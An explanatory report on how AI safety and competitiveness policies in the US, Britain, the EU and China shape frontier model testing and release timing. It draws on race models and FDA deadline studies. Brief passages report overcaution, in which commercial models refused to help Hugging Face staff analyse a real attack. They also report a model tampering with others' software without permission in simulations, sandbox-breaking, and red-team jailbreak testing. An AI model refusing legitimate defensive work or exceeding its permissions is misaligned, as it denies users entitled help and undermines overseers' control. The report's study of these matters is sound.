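# How national AI safety policy affects when frontier models are released and how they are tested

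## Frontier model releases, the tests before them, and the policies that bear on both

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Few companies can train one. The main frontier developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their new models usually go through weeks or months of testing and limited use before general release, when any customer can use them. Since 2023, some governments have asked developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, or to let government experts do so. Others have withdrawn such requests so that their companies could move faster, and the United States has alternated between the two approaches.

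### From the end of training to the public

Training has two parts. In pretraining the model learns from a very large body of text and other data; in post-training the developer shapes its behaviour, including its refusals of harmful requests. Along the way the developer saves copies, called snapshots. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop people from using a model for harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, describes both kinds of copy. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards.)

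Because of the snapshots, training has no clear end date. Testers can save time by starting on an early copy, but their results then describe a model slightly different from the one customers get. This happened with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The newsletter writer thezvi pointed out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had received an early version that was better at AI research than the released one.

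Developers often use a model internally, for their own work, long before customers get access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) puts this stage at weeks or months. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Before giving them access, Anthropic reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours, its first such review ahead of wide internal use. OpenAI has since added a similar step, which its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls a "blocking" evaluation because staff cannot use the model until it is complete. A one-day review causes little delay by itself, though a bad result could cause much more.

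The developer's own tests overlap with internal use and make up most of the testing. Anthropic ran most evaluations of two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in-house, according to their *System Card* (2026). Staff checked, among other things, whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon, how well they could break into computer systems, how much they sped up AI research, and whether they worked around the limits set for them. Staff also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

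Some of this work is quick to repeat. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier test periods against GPT-6 Astra and added automated attacks. Repairs take longer because the developer has to change the model or its filters and then test again. Anthropic said it spent "the past few months" on safeguards before releasing a Mythos-class model to the general public, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recalls an earlier case of long preparation, in which OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4 in March 2023.

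Outside testers, when developers use them, examine a model before launch. Some work for governments and others for private organisations. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), METR and the firm Frontier Design all examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) surveyed published evaluation reports in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and found that testers' access before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days. Testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

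Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks of access can find obvious weaknesses using ready-made methods, but usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Longer access gives firmer results, but it also occupies the developer's staff and may delay the launch. Over 20 business days, the model may also change so much that the testers end up having studied a different one. Common standards would reduce the delay by shortening negotiations over terms, and a developer can help by appointing one person to deal with the testers.

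Late repairs to safeguards are difficult to verify before release. OpenAI fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards shortly before launch, and UK AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Testing can continue after release, but *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that before launch, the developer can still change the safeguards ahead of the first misuse.

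Many models now go to trusted partner organisations before they go to the public. Mythos Preview went only to partners doing defensive security work, about 50 organisations at first and roughly 200 by early June 2026. The rollout of GPT-6 Astra was much faster. A limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that paying users would follow "over the coming days". A staged release can bring the first launch forward while delaying general release, so a single release date can hide a gap of days or months between the two.

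Developers can still restrict what users get from a model after its general release. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, uses separate programs called classifiers to screen requests and pass risky questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. Anthropic set them to err on the side of blocking. It did the same with Fable 5.1 in September, accepting that the filters would stop some harmless work, and the next version in November blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing. Strict filters let a developer release a model sooner and refine the filters later. Computing power also limits access. Anthropic planned to drop Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*.

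Developers also monitor their models after release. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 for 30 days to spot new kinds of attack, and OpenAI checks for signs of model misbehavior whenever customers use Astra with tools. This monitoring doesn't delay launch and may even allow an earlier one, since a developer that expects to catch misuse afterwards has less reason to wait. Governments can also intervene after release. In the summer of 2026, the US government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) discusses this shutdown alongside the two-week restricted launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

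### Two kinds of policy

A safety-oriented policy is government action whose stated aim is to reduce harm from AI, for example by testing, reporting or review. A competitiveness-oriented policy is government action whose stated aim is faster development or a national lead, for example by removing or blocking rules. Both definitions describe a policy's aims, which may differ from its effects. A safety rule that requires only what developers already do will cause no delay, and repealing it will not speed anything up. A review might even help a company sell its model because, as De Mooy notes, the company could say the model had passed.

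A single measure can also aim to promote both innovation and security. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but also tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme for government access to the models most capable of hacking before their release. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes Trump's spokeswoman as saying that the order would "balance innovation and security". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Trump had declined to sign a draft with a 90-day access period because he feared it would stifle innovation. He signed the order less than two weeks later, with the period cut to 30 days.

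The table below lists the main policy changes in four jurisdictions. Its information on the EU's code of practice comes from *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The last three US entries come from *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

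| Date | Where | Policy turn |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | China | Interim rules on public generative AI services take effect |
| October 2023 | US | President Biden signs an order on AI safety, with reporting duties for developers of the largest models |
| November 2023 | Britain | The government hosts the first AI Safety Summit and launches its AI Safety Institute |
| May 2024 | Britain, South Korea | Developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit |
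| August 2024 | EU | The AI Act enters into force |
| January 2025 | US | President Trump revokes the 2023 order |
| February 2025 | Britain | The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | US | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| July 2025 | EU | The Commission publishes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| August 2025 | EU | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
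| September 2025 | US | California enacts SB 53, a disclosure law for frontier developers |
| December 2025 | US | Trump signs an order against state AI laws; New York enacts the RAISE Act |
| January 2026 | China | An amended Cybersecurity Law, with a new article on AI, takes effect |
| June 2026 | US | Trump signs the order on voluntary pre-release access |
| Summer 2026 | US | An export-control order shuts down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days |
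| August 2026 | US | The White House completes its testing framework and keeps it unpublished |
| September 2026 | US | Trump and six AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord |
| December 2026 | US | Officials and the companies set dates for the accord's audits and internal controls |

### What can be measured

The most direct measure of timing is the number of days from a request to general release. The request may be a developer's application for government review or registration, and the count stops when any customer can use the model. The starting point is often unclear. De Mooy complains that in the American scheme nobody has defined when the clock starts, what would justify an extension, or what happens when time runs out. The 30 days in the June order also end at the launch to trusted partners, so the wait for general release can be longer than 30 days.

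The EU code calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but whether a testing period meets that standard can depend on how the time is counted. METR received access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. That is the longest documented window among the models compared in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. It comes to exactly 20 business days if METR kept its access until the release, which is unclear from the public record. METR's active work took three weeks, which is a week short of the standard. Testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, a quarter of the standard by either count.

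The number of days spent testing a model means little unless the kind of test is also known. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only put questions to the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and lets testers train it further on their own data. White-box access gives testers full access to the model. A short test with deep access may find dangers that a long test from outside would miss, so a policy that lengthened testing but reduced access would not clearly improve it. The value of a test also depends on which dangers the testers looked for and whether they had the version that customers eventually received.

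Whether test results are public is the easiest thing to check, but published reports differ in how much a reader can verify. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on this point. Government test results are harder to obtain. De Mooy writes that days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed.

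### Why cause is hard to show

Suppose a government introduces a review and the next model comes out a month later than people expected. Showing that the review caused the delay would require knowing when the developer would have released the model without it. That counterfactual date is almost never available, because developers keep their planned dates secret. The public record is reasonably good on what a rule requires, patchy on what developers did after it, and almost empty on what they would have done anyway.

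Statistics are of limited help because there are so few releases. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 8 flagship releases by seven leading developers in 2023 (from March), 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The 2025 total averages three or four per developer, and American policy changed more than once that year.

The trend is also weak evidence that revoking the 2023 safety order sped up releases. Releases doubled in the year Trump revoked it, but the pace had already risen the year before, and two of the seven companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are Chinese.

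Competition and computing shortages also affect release dates. A security executive quoted by Help Net Security thought Anthropic released Fable 5 partly because being first matters, though this is an outsider's guess about motive. The subscription limits on Fable 5 show the effect of the shortages.

New capabilities may matter most, and Mythos Preview is the clearest example. Anthropic withheld it from the public because of what it could do to other people's software. No law required this, and Anthropic said its own safety framework (a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold) did not either. If the June order had come three months earlier, many observers would surely have credited the government with the delay.

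When a developer launches a model in one region and holds it back in another, the first launch date gives at least a rough idea of when the second launch would have happened under different rules. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* makes this comparison for 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Something other than regulation could explain a given gap, and the paper relies on public sources to determine the cause. A dated government order that takes a model off the market is easier to interpret because the cause is documented.

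## How competition and regulation set the time a developer spends on testing

Developers keep their planned release dates secret, but a simple model of their decision can predict which policies would lengthen testing and which would shorten it.

### The cost of one more week

Suppose a developer has a trained model and must choose how many weeks, T, to test it before general release. Each week of delay costs the developer an amount c, mostly in lost or postponed sales. Testing has a benefit too, because it lowers the loss the developer should expect from lawsuits, departing customers or a forced withdrawal. That expected loss would be L if the developer released the model untested. Assume that each week of tests and repairs removes the same fraction of whatever loss remains, at a rate k. After T weeks the expected loss is then L·e^(−kT), and the developer wants to make this total as small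 as possible:

total cost = cT + L·e^(−kT)

Early weeks of testing remove a lot of expected loss and later weeks remove less. The developer should continue while another week removes more than it costs, and stop when the two are equal. After T weeks, testing removes loss at a rate of kL·e^(−kT) per week. Setting that equal to c and solving for T gives the best testing time:

T∗ = (1/k) · ln(kL/c)

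If kL is smaller than c, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, and the developer releases at once.

Suppose a hypothetical developer has k = 0.25, L = $400 million and c = $20 million. Each week of testing then removes about 22% of the remaining loss, and the best testing time is ln(kL/c)/k = ln(5)/0.25, or about 6.4 weeks. If a close rival is about to launch, customers who would have waited may leave, and c might double to $40 million. The best time then falls to 3.7 weeks. A rule that also delays rivals has the opposite effect, because customers have fewer places to go. If it halves c to $10 million, the best time rises to 9.2 weeks.

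How much a government review delays a model's release depends on when the review starts. A 30-day review that runs in parallel with the developer's own tests delays release only if the developer would otherwise have tested for less than 30 days (4.3 weeks). A review that starts after the developer has finished testing and frozen the model always delays release by its full length.

| Situation | Weekly cost of delay | Best testing time | Expected loss left at release | Total time with parallel review | Total time with review afterwards |
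|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | $20m | 6.4 weeks | $80m | 6.4 weeks | 10.7 weeks |
| Close rival | $40m | 3.7 weeks | $160m | 4.3 weeks | 8.0 weeks |
| Rule also delays rivals | $10m | 9.2 weeks | $40m | 9.2 weeks | 13.5 weeks |

The column for expected loss assumes no review. The parallel review therefore affects only the developer with a close rival, which would otherwise have released the riskiest model, and delays it by about four days. If the developer spends those days on more testing, the expected loss at release falls from $160 million to about $137 million. A review after testing delays every developer by a month, including the one that had already tested for nine weeks. That developer might also cut its own tests short if it expects the reviewers to find the same faults and leave time to fix them. Its model would then be released later than it would without a review,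 with less testing by the people who know it best.

The developer's expected loss at release is c/k, whatever the size of L. A developer with a more dangerous model tests for longer, but stops when the expected loss has fallen to the same level. Stricter liability raises L, so it lengthens testing without lowering the developer's own expected loss at release. Competition raises the cost of delay, c, and the expected loss at release rises in proportion.

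Better testing raises k. If k doubles to 0.5 in the first case, the best testing time falls from 6.4 weeks to 4.6, and the remaining loss falls by half, to $40 million. Shorter testing periods, such as those reported in 2025, may therefore mean that the tests have improved.

The formula's largest omission is harm to outsiders. L includes only what the developer stands to lose, and people hurt by a misused model may never be able to make the developer pay. Suppose the full expected harm from an untested release is $1.6 billion and the developer would bear a quarter of it. With the same c and k, counting all the harm would raise the testing time from 6.4 weeks to 12. The cost of delay to society also differs from the cost to the developer. Society loses little when a sale goes to a rival, but users who wait for a useful model bear a loss that may not appear in the developer's accounts.

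### Racing with rivals

So far c has been fixed, but it depends on how fast rivals move, and they are making the same calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum M, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

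A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − E, where E is enmity. At E = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at E = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Every team then picks the same s and has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by M, and winning instead of losing is worth s × E. The reduction also makes disaster slightly more likely if that team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by the same small amount divided by n. The gain and loss balance at s = M/(E·n), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Adding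 teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own lower safety, while the gain from lowering safety stays as large as before.

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the gap between the top two teams. To overtake the leader, the second team must cut its safety below the leader's by more than the gap. It stops wanting to do so when the leader's safety level falls to the gap divided by E, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (E = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.3 can therefore keep a safety level of only 0.3. The table shows the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas when M is 2 and E is 1.

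| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information increases the danger here because teams that learn they are weak, or that a rival is close, take the most risk. But public information can be safer than private information when enmity between teams is low and capability matters little. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the danger, because a weak and reckless team is then unlikely to win.

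The assumption that the top score always wins matters a lot. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead assumes that luck also affects the outcome, so a small lead only improves a team's odds. In this model, teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the extra recklessness of teams that learn they are close. Public information is therefore safer than private information, except when a small lead nearly decides the race.

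Both models also have a single race with a single prize. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, and a company that is second in March can lead in June. Developers should therefore be less tempted to shorten testing than they are in the table, unless they believe that a particular lead would be permanent.

Information about what rivals are doing may help even where information about their strength does harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep developing a technology until they choose to stop, with a growing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither develops the technology past the point at which it would stop even if it thought its rival had already stopped. A firm that reaches this point can stop safely, because its rival will see this and stop too. If news of a stop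 travels slowly enough, the firms can race until disaster strikes. Faster news doesn't always help, because when the firms only partly trust each other, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

A second paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race, and when it is high, they keep pace with safety research. In between, firms in identical circumstances may race or hold back, depending on what they expect of each other. Holding back becomes harder when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

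These papers are about how fast firms develop AI, which is a bigger decision than how long to test one model. Still, they suggest that it matters which facts a government makes public. A developer that learns a rival's model is also under review can expect to lose little by waiting, but it may expect to lose a lot if it learns that the rival's unreleased model is almost as good as its own.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up 338 participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending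 on the group.

The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but choices did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. However, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had just made one. The effect in the paper's title was weaker. Players tended to make more unsafe choices when they were behind, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers found both patterns in exploratory analyses after their predictions had failed, and the players were not running AI companies. If developers do behave this way, a rival's early launch could shorten testing by more than the lost sales would justify.

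### Who loses time when a model is held back

Delaying a release affects not only the developer but everyone who would have used the model, for good or ill. Commey (2026) models this effect in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* for open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. Commey starts from the fact that people denied one model can look for a substitute. They might steal a copy, train their own model on another model's outputs, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign release. A well-funded criminal group may manage this sooner than a hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software. If so, withholding the model delays defenders more than attackers.

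In the model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute for the unreleased AI model at a constant rate. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After a year without a release, an attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, and a defender has a 50% chance. If the AI model is equally useful to both, releasing it at that point therefore adds more to defenders' capabilities than to sophisticated attackers'.

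Broad release can still do more harm than good. Opportunistic attackers, who lack the skill or money to find a substitute, gain almost the full benefit of a public model. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy. The model could also be more useful for attack than for defence. Commey finds that, with everything else fixed, there can be a threshold for how fast sophisticated attackers find substitutes, above which broad release does more good than control and below which it does less. In some cases there is no threshold, because misuse by opportunists is so serious that control is always better, or the benefits of access are so large that release always is.

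The analysis compares four policies: controlled access through the developer, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate open release with safeguards, and immediate open release with hardly any. The second resembles a staged release. It gives defenders a real head start only if they put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate d, attackers find substitutes at a rate a, and the window lasts w years, the chance of this is

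d/(d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a)w))

At the baseline, defenders' deployment rate d is 2.5 a year, so deployment takes nearly five months on average. The chance is then about 18% with a 30-day window and about 70% with a one-year window. A longer window hardly helps, because the chance can never exceed 72%. With slower defenders (d = 0.5) and faster attackers (a = 4), a one-year window gives only 11%. The result depends on how quickly the selected organisations fix their systems, and the length of the window is a poor guide to that.

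With the baseline inputs, the best policy is early access for defenders lasting 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of immediate open release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation. The inputs are assumptions, and the ranking changes with them. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open release with safeguards came first in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimally restricted release in 7%. With wider input ranges, controlled access came first in 32%.

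No one has yet measured the rates. The closest figure comes from UK AISI, which estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind comparable closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months in its 2025 evaluations. If that gap keeps shrinking, withholding a model gains less time. But the gap between release dates doesn't measure how long a particular attacker needs to obtain a model and use it.

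Restrictions on AI models can hinder defenders, as an incident in July 2026 showed. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the company's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack. The models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. One incident can't show how often this happens, but counting only blocked attacks would miss this drawback of strict safeguards.

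A developer's commercial interests may favor releasing a model too late or too early. Controlled access protects subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer, so a company can profit from restricting access to a model for longer than the public interest requires. Another company may release its model's weights too early, to win users or undercut a competitor, while others are harmed by misuse.

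### Rules that may be coming

An expected rule can change release dates before it is adopted. Developers who expect new requirements but don't know the details have a reason to wait, and sometimes a stronger reason to hurry. Economists have long studied both responses in races between firms, where a firm may delay an investment to keep its options open or move early to get ahead of a rival. Fudenberg and Koh cite work on both as precursors to their own. Applying these ideas to pending regulation goes beyond that work, but the testing formula makes it easy to try.

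The developer with no close rival would normally release after 6.4 weeks. If the government is due to announce its rules four weeks later, waiting for them costs the developer $80 million in delay, but the extra testing reduces its expected loss by about $51 million, for a net cost of about $29 million. If there is an even chance that the new rules would force the developer to withdraw and rebuild a model it had already released, waiting is worthwhile when the rebuild would cost more than about $59 million.

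Suppose instead that the rule adds a 30-day review after testing but exempts any model already on the market. Missing the cut-off date would delay the launch by 4.3 weeks and cost the developer about $86 million. To avoid that, the developer would be willing to launch after as little as 1.7 weeks of testing, which would leave an expected loss of about $260 million instead of $80 million. Even if the rule had only a 50% chance of taking effect, the developer would be willing to launch after 2.9 weeks of testing. A safety rule with a generous exemption could therefore cause the least-tested release of all, shortly before the rule takes effect.

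A rule that covers only new models gives developers a reason to release before it takes effect. If the rule also covers models already released, an early launch gains little and may be expensive to undo. Competition encourages early release in both cases, because it increases what a developer loses by waiting another week.

### Deadlines for reviewers: the evidence from drugs

Governments often set deadlines for reviewers to try to limit the delay from a review. AI reviews are too new to show how deadlines affect their quality, but drug reviews have a long record. Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limits for deciding on new drugs. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. By 2008 it was promising to decide 90% of applications within 10 months, and fees paid for about half of its $680 million budget for new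 drug reviews.

In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that 14% of drugs the FDA approved close to a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of drugs it approved at other times. They counted drugs that left the market or received a "black box" warning, a prominent notice of serious risk.

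The FDA objected that the study's data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five black box warnings but said that the agency's own records had missed some of them too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* (2008) reports that, after correction, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The correction reduced the ratio between the two rates from nearly five to one to three to one. Because those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, a few warnings could noticeably change the ratio.

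Another difficulty is that the drugs approved near the deadline may have been different to begin with. A drug with worrying trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause trouble later, even if nobody rushed. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tried to account for this with a longer record and statistical matching of similar drugs. They again found that decisions clustered just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. They suspected that the problems came from the last stage of the review, when officials settle the label and the plans for managing a drug's risks. They also acknowledged that deadlines might do more good than harm by getting useful drugs to patients sooner.

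In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later reanalysed the data after correcting what they called clear errors and adding factors that the 2012 paper had left out. They found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and safety problems. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also responded to the 2008 study, so both sides had a position to defend.

Some of the best evidence comes from unwritten deadlines. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. December accounted for 18.64% of approvals, more than twice an even monthly share. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths.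 The calendar has nothing to do with how difficult a drug is to assess, so differences between the drugs are a less likely explanation, though companies could still influence the pattern by choosing when to apply. Together, the studies leave little doubt that reviewers hurry to meet deadlines. It is plausible, though disputed, that this makes drugs less safe.

The same hurry could affect an AI review. Work on safeguards, like work on drug labels, tends to come last, as OpenAI's late repair to GPT-5.5 showed. But Carpenter, the lead author of the drug studies, is cautious about the comparison. Carpenter and Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a drug is a fixed molecule, while a developer or customer can alter an AI model after approval and change its risks. Drug reviewers also know most of what can go wrong. They can measure liver damage and estimate its probability, whereas AI may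 cause harms that nobody has thought to test for.

Drug regulators can usually see that a trial is taking place, and a drug that fails its trials is harmless in storage. An AI developer, however, can run tests without officials knowing, and its model can be stolen or misused before release. A deadline for the final review does not reduce these earlier risks.

The FDA can also refuse to approve a drug. Carpenter and Ezell explain that this veto makes companies test more than they otherwise would, since the agency's standard is higher than their own. Companies also want to stay on good terms with an agency that will judge their next product. In the testing formula, a veto sets a minimum standard of evidence that the developer must meet however high its cost of delay. A voluntary review sets no such minimum. The Cato Institute argued in July 2026 that the American AI review might have become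 an "FDA for AI" in practice, but also complained that nobody knew what would make a model safe enough to release. Without a known standard, a developer can't tell how much more testing would satisfy the reviewers.

Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to keep their promises to study drugs after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the agency approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. A government that shortens its AI review on the understanding that testing will continue after launch would need a way to make sure it does.

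The drug studies will be hard to repeat for AI. The 2008 comparison's findings depended on about two dozen safety problems, even though it covered 314 drugs. AI developers have released far fewer flagship models, and few of those went through any government review with a deadline.

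## Government testing under voluntary agreements in the United States and Britain

Two government institutes, CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain, test frontier models before release. Unlike the FDA, they cannot keep a product off the market. Developers choose whether to give them access to a model and what to do about the results.

### How a test works

Testing starts with an agreement between an institute and a developer. The American institute announced its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that the institute has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The British institute, UK AISI, expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. The two institutes also agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them, according to UK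 AISI's list of updates.

The developer then gives the institute a version of the model that customers may never see. CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Some testing can take place on classified systems. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information and data about its filters.

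Testers want the safeguards off so they can measure how much the model could help an attacker who got past them. Testing whether an attacker could bypass the safeguards is a separate task, and it requires the versions customers will face.

UK AISI tests models' hacking ability on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. An AI agent gets a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it alone over many steps. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on one of these ranges, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts a month later. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before. A test result can therefore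 go out of date within weeks, even if the model keeps its name.

These tests can overstate the danger because the ranges have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes. A well-guarded network would probably be harder to attack. The tests can also understate the danger because most evaluations cap the computing power an agent may use. UK AISI found that raising the cap changed which tasks agents could solve, so a test that is short or uses little computing power may miss abilities that a patient attacker would find.

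UK AISI was also testing models' chemical and biological knowledge by May 2024. Biological testing may include attacking the safeguards as well as measuring what the model knows. From May 2025, the institute tried to get past OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and in GPT-5. The two sides met roughly weekly, and OpenAI supplied special configurations for probing particular weaknesses, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). With such access, testers can find failures that an outside attacker would struggle to reproduce.

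The institute reports its findings to the developer, which can then repair the model or its filters. In the United States, experts from other agencies may join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Any public report may come much later. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release but published one of its more worrying findings on 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after the first customers got the model. In simulations, Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to tamper without permission with software that other people rely on.

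The developer makes the final decision on release. After the June 2026 order on pre-release access, a US official said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*.

### Two new names

Both governments described their early joint tests as safety work. The British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, both after the developers had released the models. According to Longterm Wiki, the o1 test covered hacking, biology and software development, and compared the model with existing ones. The comparison matters because a model that can give detailed help with pathogens adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere.

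Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and leave questions of bias and free speech alone. But its research stayed broad. Over the next fifteen months it published work on chatbots and voters, AI persuasion, AI's effect on workers' productivity, and models' tendency to flatter their users. It also continued to test whether models would deceive or sabotage the people in charge of them.

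The United States used harsher language when it renamed its AI Safety Institute in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Yet FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's main role as "more or less the same". It would still test models, draft voluntary standards and negotiate agreements with developers.

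CAISI's new task list included cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical misuse, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The o1 test had covered two of those three. The biggest addition was foreign AI, which CAISI was to examine for hidden access points and malicious behaviour. Its public work also shifted toward foreign AI, with comparisons of leading Chinese and American models.

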